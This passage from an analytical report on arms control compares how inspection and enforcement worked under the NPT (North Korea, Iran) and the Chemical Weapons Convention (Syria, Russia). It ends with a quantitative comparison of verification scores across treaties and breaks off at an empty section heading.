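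American satellite photographs showed two sites that North Korea had tried to disguise and that seemed to hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. Its safeguards agreements had always allowed it to request such visits beyond the declared sites. North Korea answered that these were military sites and that the agency was acting on intelligence from an enemy. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

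The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but imposed no penalty. China, which could veto sanctions, did not want them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made. The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang and reopened talks.

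Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. The United States left the original violation unresolved for years in exchange for a freeze it could verify.

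The freeze held for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that would have made far more plutonium. But the reactors it had been promised fell years behind schedule, and it secretly acquired enrichment technology from Pakistan. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the fuel deliveries stopped. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all its notice in 1993.

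The board went back to the Security Council, which again imposed no sanctions. North Korea separated the plutonium from the 8,000 rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, about fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

Better inspection could have accounted for the missing plutonium, but it probably would not have prevented the test, because by 2003 North Korea was breaking the rules openly. The case fits the weak-enforcement explanation almost exactly, though the governments concerned had serious reasons to hold back. A war might have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, and China feared a collapse on its border.

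### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities it had not declared to the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that some of the group's information later proved accurate. The most important site was an enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran argued it did not yet have to declare under the old 180-day rule. Inspectors then found that Iran had imported and enriched uranium in secret, which no version of the rules allowed.

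Britain, France and Germany tried negotiation first, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exiles' announcement, but Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

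The July 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

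Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. Inspectors could follow its uranium from the mines for 25 years and watch the production of centrifuge parts for 20. To cheat, Iran would therefore have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts, as well as a secret plant. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspected site, a commission of the parties could require it to let them in within 24 days of the request.

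President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Trump objected to the expiry dates and to what the deal left out, including missiles and Iran's support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents Israel had taken from a Tehran warehouse. The documents described weapons work from before 2004, and critics said this proved Iran had never told the whole truth.

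The critics had a point, since the IAEA later found traces of undeclared uranium at several old sites. But this was mostly evidence about Iran's past conduct, and Trump had promised to end the deal long before he saw it. A cleaner record would not have removed the deal's expiry dates or stopped Iran's missiles. The US exit best fits the domestic-politics explanation, because the previous administration had accepted the same terms with less evidence that Iran would keep them.

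Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them openly. It passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019, enriched to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April, after sabotage at Natanz. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors kept measuring the declared uranium but could no longer monitor centrifuge production.

### From the non-compliance finding to war

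On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

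When the attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, the stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would still have had to enrich it further for a standard weapon.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Because of the strikes, the IAEA also no longer knew where the uranium was. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2025) replied that a national law could not create obligations for the agency and that the safeguards agreement remained in force. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement, according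 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used a clause in the 2015 arrangements that allowed any one of them to restore UN sanctions without risking a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, although Russia and China called this invalid. The clause avoided the veto threat that had protected North Korea in the Security Council, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. American sanctions had been hurting Iran's economy since 2018, so the three countries had less left to threaten it with. In November, after the board adopted another critical resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

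Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, killing the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know exactly where it is. Inspectors were due to see it on the day the 2025 strikes began.

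Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. Early in 2026, commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored much of its enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the IAEA asked to visit. Under the agency's standard, inspectors should have checked the highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

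The military response set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also meant that nobody outside Iran can confidently locate the uranium stock that inspectors had previously measured. In June 2026 the IAEA board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to express regret over Iran's failure to correct its non-compliance, but it still did not specify when it would send the required report to the Security Council.

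### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran blames the loss of monitoring on the countries that bombed it. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran also accuses the agency of helping the attackers, a charge that combines several complaints.

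One objection is that the IAEA gave Israel an excuse to attack Iran. Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei said that the attackers had used allegations made at the agency as a "final pretext". *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war* (Stickings, 2025) reports that Grossi called it "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as a green light for an attack. Israel could not have prepared an air campaign of that size overnight, although the timing was certainly convenient. An inspectorate would also be of little use if it kept quiet whenever someone might misuse its findings.

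A more serious complaint is that the agency leaked secrets. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported the accusation in September 2026. Two months later Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). According to Iran International, Grossi had already called the claim that IAEA data enabled the attacks an "absurd narrative" and said that the agency did not share confidential inspection information.

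The public evidence for leaks is thin. In 2025 Iran released documents that Iranian sources said proved "complete coordination" between the agency and Israel (Ynet, *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). The Jerusalem Post found that some were publicly available records of Grossi's visits. The locations of Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow had been public for years, so the attackers hardly needed a leak to find them. Iraq made a similar complaint about UN inspectors in the 1990s and had better evidence for it.

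Iran's strongest argument against inspections now is that they could show the United States where to bomb. In November 2025 the board told Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. The United States sits on that board, so it would learn where the surviving uranium is if inspectors found it and reported it as asked. Washington has also threatened further attacks and offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to inspections, but that does not answer this fear.

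The trade-off between transparency and security is at its most severe here, but it explains Iran's recent refusals better than its earlier ones. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the strikes. The law behind that decision followed the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, so security probably played some part, but the law made continued cooperation conditional on sanctions relief.

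### Talk of leaving, and a failed conference

In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) quoted Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, as saying Iran would not leave because senior officials had instructed against it. He thought leaving would make sense only once Iran had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could be harmful. By late November parliament was still waiting for the leadership to decide.

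His reasoning helps explain why Iran has stayed in the treaty. Iran already keeps inspectors away from nearly all its nuclear sites, so leaving would give it little extra secrecy. Iran would also lose its best legal argument, that nuclear-armed states attacked the safeguarded sites of an NPT member. By the three measures of durability, the treaty still legally binds Iran, its verification has mostly stopped, and nobody outside the country can be sure whether Iran is observing the ban on weapons.

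The dispute also dominated the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the final draft said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping some criticism of Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president decided there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

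Members therefore could not agree on a sentence that mostly repeated what the treaty already requires of Iran. They were also unhappy about disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agree on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less.

Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, points out that three Review Conferences in a row have now failed for the first time. But each failed over a different dispute: a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, a Russian-occupied power plant in Ukraine in 2022, and Iran in 2026. The failures changed no one's legal duties, and no member left because of them. They are better evidence of bad relations among governments than that many countries will soon rush to build nuclear weapons.

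### Why nearly every member has stayed

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Most NPT members probably never wanted a bomb. It is expensive, it might frighten the neighbours into building their own, and few countries face an enemy that only nuclear weapons could deter. About a hundred members have so little nuclear material that the IAEA hardly inspects them, so inspections cannot be what keeps them in the treaty. Downs and colleagues' warning about undemanding agreements applies here, since the NPT requires most members to forgo a weapon they had no plans to acquire.

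The Non-Proliferation Treaty is much more demanding for countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced industries and dangerous neighbours. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it can threaten to withdraw that protection. It used this pressure to stop secret weapons programmes in South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s. In Taiwan the decisive evidence came from a scientist who had been informing the CIA. Guarantees can lose their value, however. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

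Supplier controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed in 1992 to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They later made an exception for India. The controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

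Safeguards have a modest record of catching cheats. The IAEA's board has found six members in non-compliance, and in most of those cases someone other than a routine inspector produced the first evidence.

| Country | Year of finding | How the violation came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors with special UN powers, after a war | The UN dismantled the programme |
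| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor's plutonium experiment | No penalty |
| North Korea | 1993 | IAEA samples, supported by American satellite photographs | Withdrawal in 2003, nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya's admission, after Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts | Libya gave up the programme |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | An exile group, then IAEA samples | Sanctions, a deal, more breaches and war |
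| Syria | 2011 | Foreign intelligence on a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | The Security Council took no action |

This count understates the effect of safeguards because it leaves out governments that never tried to cheat for fear of inspectors. Nobody knows how many there were, but the governments that did cheat mostly built secret facilities instead of taking material from declared ones, which suggests that inspections had some deterrent effect. Building in secret delayed them by years and gave foreign intelligence agencies more to find.

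Safeguards also make the other restraints work better. Suppliers can sell a reactor with less worry if inspectors will track its fuel. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, which is over a thousand significant quantities. Its neighbours would find this much harder to tolerate without the IAEA's cameras and seals.

Safeguards therefore deserve little credit for the many members that have no nuclear industry and don't want a bomb. They deserve more for the few dozen that could build one, although American protection and pressure probably mattered more for the members that came closest to doing so. The clearest success of safeguards is that no member is known to have built a bomb with material still under them. Even North Korea had to break the seals and expel the inspectors before it could use its 8,000 fuel rods, and other governments knew within days.

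## The Chemical Weapons Convention: strong inspection powers and uneven enforcement

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for international inspectors to search almost any place on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Neither the INF Treaty nor the NPT gives its members such a strong power. Yet no member has used it, even though Syria attacked its own citizens with sarin and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an English city.

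The OPCW, based in The Hague, has 193 members. Its inspectors establish the facts, and an Executive Council of 41 member governments then decides how to respond. The yearly conference of all members can impose penalties.

### Declared stocks and chemical factories

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a member may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill a bomb. Each new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the parts of its civilian industry that could make more. Inspectors check the weapons against the declaration, seal the stores and watch the member destroy the weapons. When a destruction plant is running, they stay on site and monitor the work with cameras.

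Eight countries declared stocks, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States and Russia owned more than 90% of the total. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky processed its last sarin rocket.

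Both countries had missed the final deadline of April 2012. The other members let them continue destroying their weapons, with extra reporting, because the delays came from high costs, technical trouble and local opposition to incinerators. A penalty would not have sped up the work. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought this kind of violation was typical, with a government that wants to comply but can't do so in time.

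The tonnage also makes the convention look more demanding than it was. In 1985 Congress had ordered the American army to destroy most of its stock, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention required them to destroy the remaining 5,000 tonnes each, and added a deadline and inspectors. It also applied to countries such as India, which had denied having chemical weapons before joining.

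For civilian industry, the convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for peaceful purposes.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | A member may hold one tonne in all, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Limited | Inspectors may visit a plant that handles more than 10 tonnes a year, at 48 hours' notice |
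| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics | Large | Inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year, at 120 hours' notice |

Inspectors can also visit factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making weapons. By June 2014, inspectors had carried out over 5,500 inspections of all kinds and visited more than 2,000 of the 5,000 or so declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. These visits are cooperative and limited to declared sites, so finding a secret plant is left to challenge inspections.

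### Challenge inspections

In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty with "anytime, anywhere" inspections. As with the INF Treaty, the United States later had second thoughts, and by 1991 its defence officials were worried about what foreign inspectors might see at sites unrelated to chemical weapons. Britain had meanwhile tested inspections at its own military bases and concluded that a host could let inspectors in and still protect its secrets. The negotiators built the final rules on this idea, known as managed access.

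A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection by naming the site and the suspected violation. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The timetable, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the host at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It can dispute the site's boundary and keep the team outside for up to 108 hours after landing. The inspectors then have 84 hours to do their work, unless the host agrees to more.

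A cheater could therefore have about a day to drive equipment away unrecorded and five days to clean up. That may not be enough to hide the evidence, because nerve agents break down into chemicals that can remain in soil and concrete for years.

Article IX of the convention (also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) obliges the host to give access but lets it protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. The host can put away documents, cover equipment, switch off computers, and set the inspectors' instruments to show only whether a listed chemical is present. In a large complex, it can limit them to a certain number of rooms, which they pick at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must try to settle their doubts another way.

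This comes close to the neutral inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman thought could ease the trade-off between transparency and security. If that trade-off were the only obstacle to using such powers, we would expect some member to have used them by now.

### Why nobody has asked for one

Blocking votes are not the reason. An accused country would need 31 votes on the Council to stop an inspection, and only 15 governments sided with Syria even when members voted on punishing it.

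The greater risk for the accuser is that inspectors find nothing. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, and the searchers found none. The United States was embarrassed, and China still had a grievance years later. A challenge inspection that found nothing would do the same damage and would also let a guilty government say that the OPCW had cleared it. To lower this risk, the accuser has to know exactly which building to inspect, but naming it may reveal a spy or a tapped telephone line.

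The United States accused Iran for years of keeping a chemical weapons programme but never asked for an inspection.

Governments also worry that if they demand an inspection, they may soon have to accept one. Congress prepared for such demands in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right. Any government facing an American demand could cite that law to justify refusing.

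Even a successful inspection might not lead to a response, because the Council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, to decide on one. Starting an inspection is therefore much easier than acting on its result. Members have preferred private questions and visits at the host's invitation. As the years pass without a challenge inspection, requesting one also becomes more hostile, which probably deters governments further.

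The power may still have deterred someone, since no government can be certain that a hidden plant is safe from it. But deterrence depends on governments believing that somebody would use the power, and after almost thirty years that belief can't be very strong.

### Syria joins, and keeps some of its weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. According to Euronews, President Assad's government agreed to join the convention and hand over its chemical weapons, both to avert the air strikes and because of American and Russian pressure.

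Ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria. The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* blames both the government and the civil war for delays. A company in Texas destroyed the last of the chemicals, cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, in January 2016. Inspectors also confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared. Syria gave up its arsenal because it believed the threat of force, and no other government has given up so large a chemical arsenal in the middle of a war.

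Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW knew this early on. Since 2014 its staff have raised 26 problems with the declaration. By May 2026 they had resolved seven, and the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden or that nobody had verified, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

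Gas attacks resumed in 2014, at first mainly with chlorine. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to find out who was responsible. They attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and two mustard gas attacks to Islamic State. In October 2017 they also blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

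In 2013 the Security Council decided to impose measures on Syria if it broke its commitments. But in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. Russia then vetoed three attempts in October and November 2017 to renew the investigators' mandate, and the team had to close. Russia was fighting on Assad's side, and its veto let it block both the punishment and the investigation of its ally.

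Other governments went around the Council in two ways. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and in April 2018 it struck three more sites with Britain and France after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection might well have tested the allegations about that building. It would have been less useful in Douma, where Syria was accused of using a chemical weapon and OPCW investigators were about to go anyway. Since 2013, special rules for Syria had also let any member identify a suspicious site for inspection.

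The other way around the veto was to act through the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The staff's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. OPCW staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

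In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. The decision got 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did none of what the Council asked. In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

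Meijer (2026), in *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, calls the suspension largely symbolic, though it did send a political signal. Syria could no longer vote or sit on the Council, but this mattered little to a government that was fighting to survive and already under heavy Western sanctions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, the new government's envoy to the OPCW dates the last documented chemical attack to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fled.

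### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria declared 26 locations to the OPCW, which now thinks that more than 100 others may have been linked to chemical weapons. Between March 2025 and May 2026, OPCW teams visited over 20 of these other locations, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. At least four looked like sites Syria should have declared. During the war, a country accusing Syria could easily have sent inspectors to the wrong site if it had chosen one from this list without better intelligence.

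The biggest find came in May 2026, when a team visited several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*. Hammoud (2026) adds in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* that the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta and the bombs of the type that hit Khan Shaykhun.

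Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW refers more mildly to gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies. But a government doesn't forget dozens of bombs and rockets at several sites, especially when inspectors have been asking about its munitions for ten years. Russia took a different view, and its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", as UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026) reported.

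Syria's new government made these finds possible. By June it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. It then corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and munitions that turned out to be empty. In August inspectors saw 42 bombs destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions eliminated since 2014. On 26 November the state news agency announced the destruction of a first missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

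The work is slow even with a willing host. Inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of threats and could not return for weeks. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army is investigating.

Members rewarded Syria's cooperation before it was complete. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had met all the Council's 2020 demands. In late May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had still met none of them in full. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had already allowed the Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made", without setting a precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

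That was sensible, since the new leaders had inherited the violation and a penalty would only have discouraged them. The case also fits Roberts's 2001 finding that violators seldom return to compliance without a change of regime. Sanctions, air strikes and twelve years of questions had not got inspectors into these sites. Inspectors gained access only after the government was overthrown by rebels, who were not trying to enforce the convention.

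### Russia

Russia declared and destroyed almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it never declared the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. On 4 March 2018, a Novichok poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison.

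Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples. Designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and its high purity, but the OPCW had no mandate to say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence and later charged three of its officers. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

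More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials in the weeks after the poisoning. OPCW members agreed in 2019 to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that closely resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. This made no legal difference, because the convention counts any poison meant for killing people as a chemical weapon. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the case. Russia was required to answer within ten days and replied largely with questions of its own.

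The evidence from Ukraine is of many more attacks, but with less deadly chemicals. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under a gas attack cannot tell what they are breathing. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russian drones were dropping gas grenades into trenches to drive the defenders into the open, where other weapons could kill them. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that such attacks had become routine. By then Ukraine had counted about 9,000 of them and linked at least three deaths directly to the gas.

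At Ukraine's request, the OPCW examined grenades and soil from the front. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, it confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, but did not identify who had used it. The OPCW staff who identify attackers have a standing mandate only for Syria, although any member state can ask for their help with an attack on its own territory. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

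The United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian troops and laboratories they held responsible. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, on which it had always sat, and it failed again a year later. But members did not suspend Russia's rights, as they had Syria's, over Salisbury, Navalny or the reports from Ukraine. The State Department has raised Russian non-compliance with the convention in its annual reports, according to the Congressional Research Service, but these have had no visible effect on Moscow.

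Trapp, who helped negotiate the convention and worked at the OPCW for 13 years, wrote in 2019 that the convention's procedures for dealing with violations had worked well until chemical weapons were used in Syria. The OPCW had used advice and deadlines to correct many smaller failings, such as late or faulty declarations. In his view, the Syrian attacks and the Salisbury poisoning then split the members into hostile camps. The war in Ukraine has since made the split worse.

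### Whether exposure was a punishment

The convention has done well on two of the three measures of durability. No member has ever left, and its inspectors still work at both industrial sites and former weapons sites. Its compliance record is good for declared stocks but poor for Syria and Russia, the two governments that investigators have exposed most thoroughly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) calls strong inspection powers vital to the OPCW. They were vital for declared stocks, because few governments would have believed that all 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed without inspectors to confirm it. It is harder to credit inspection with keeping members in the convention, since most of them never had chemical weapons, and Syria and Russia stayed even though inspectors kept producing evidence against them.

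Both had good reasons to stay in the convention. Leaving would have looked like a confession and gained them little, because the penalties they faced as members were so light. Harsher penalties might have deterred more attacks, but they might also have led members to leave.

Defenders of the convention reply that exposure itself harms violators. Syria and Russia have always denied the attacks and claim no right to carry them out, so both evidently think that an admission would hurt them. Public findings gave other governments grounds for expulsions and sanctions that would have been harder to justify on the word of one intelligence service. The removal of Syria's declared stock also saved lives. The United States estimated that the Ghouta attack killed more than 1,400 people, and no later attack killed nearly as many.

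This reply is more convincing about other governments than about Assad and Putin. Armies have fought many wars since 1997, and very few have used poison gas, although that is partly because modern troops have better weapons and can protect themselves against gas. But exposing Assad's use of gas in 2017 did not prevent the Douma attack in 2018, and exposing the Salisbury poisoning did not prevent Navalny's. Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons in 2013 because he faced the prospect of American bombing, and that threat became much harder to make once Russian forces began fighting beside his own in 2015.

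Individuals may yet face more serious consequences from the evidence than their governments did. OPCW staff pass the evidence they collect to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors, and their plans for destroying the newly found Syrian weapons include preserving proof of who used them.

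## What comparison across treaties shows

The Chemical Weapons Convention has survived repeated gas attacks by one of its members, while the United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of a violation. Individual cases like these can suggest why a treaty lasted or ended, but they cannot show whether closely inspected treaties generally last longer. A few researchers have compared larger groups of agreements, and their results seem at first to count against inspection.

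### A score for verification

Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, rated the verification of 31 arms control agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this at a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University organised in April 2026, using the university's database of agreements. The score combines six things:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has (weight 2.0)
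- how much access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors come from a third party or from the other side (a lower weight)
- what the agreement provides about national technical means (a lower weight)

The published scores cover eight agreements, including the four that scored highest. This report has not yet discussed two of the eight, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps military activity out of Antarctica, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor.

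| Agreement | Score | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 48.82 | Collapsed after the US exit in 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force, but without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
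| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

Leaving out Open Skies, which is hard to classify, the four agreements with the strongest verification have all ended, and the three with the weakest are all in force. If four of the seven had ended at random, the chance that they would be exactly the four with the strongest verification is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these are selected examples and the other 23 agreements might look different.

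The scores are debatable. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main members inspect any station at any time, which is more access than New START gave, yet it scores less than a third as much. The formula seems to give higher scores to treaties with many separate procedures. It also gives little weight to independent inspectors, which favours treaties between two powers that inspect each other. Anyone can change the weights in an online tool, but no set of weights is obviously right.

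Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, found a similar pattern in 29 agreements that had entered into force. A lack of verification was associated with a long life, which she defined as more than 24 years. She warns that this does not mean one causes the other. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification, including two voluntary groups of nuclear exporters, which have little in common with a missile treaty. Most of the agreements that did not fit her pattern were too young to have reached 24 years.

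Budlong also cites Andrew Reddie, who studied compliance rather than how long treaties lasted. He found a substantial risk of violations both in agreements with no verification and in those with challenge inspections. Challenge inspections cannot have caused the violations in the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least, because nobody has ever requested one under that treaty. More likely, negotiators asked for strong inspection powers because they expected cheating.

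### Why the pattern is misleading

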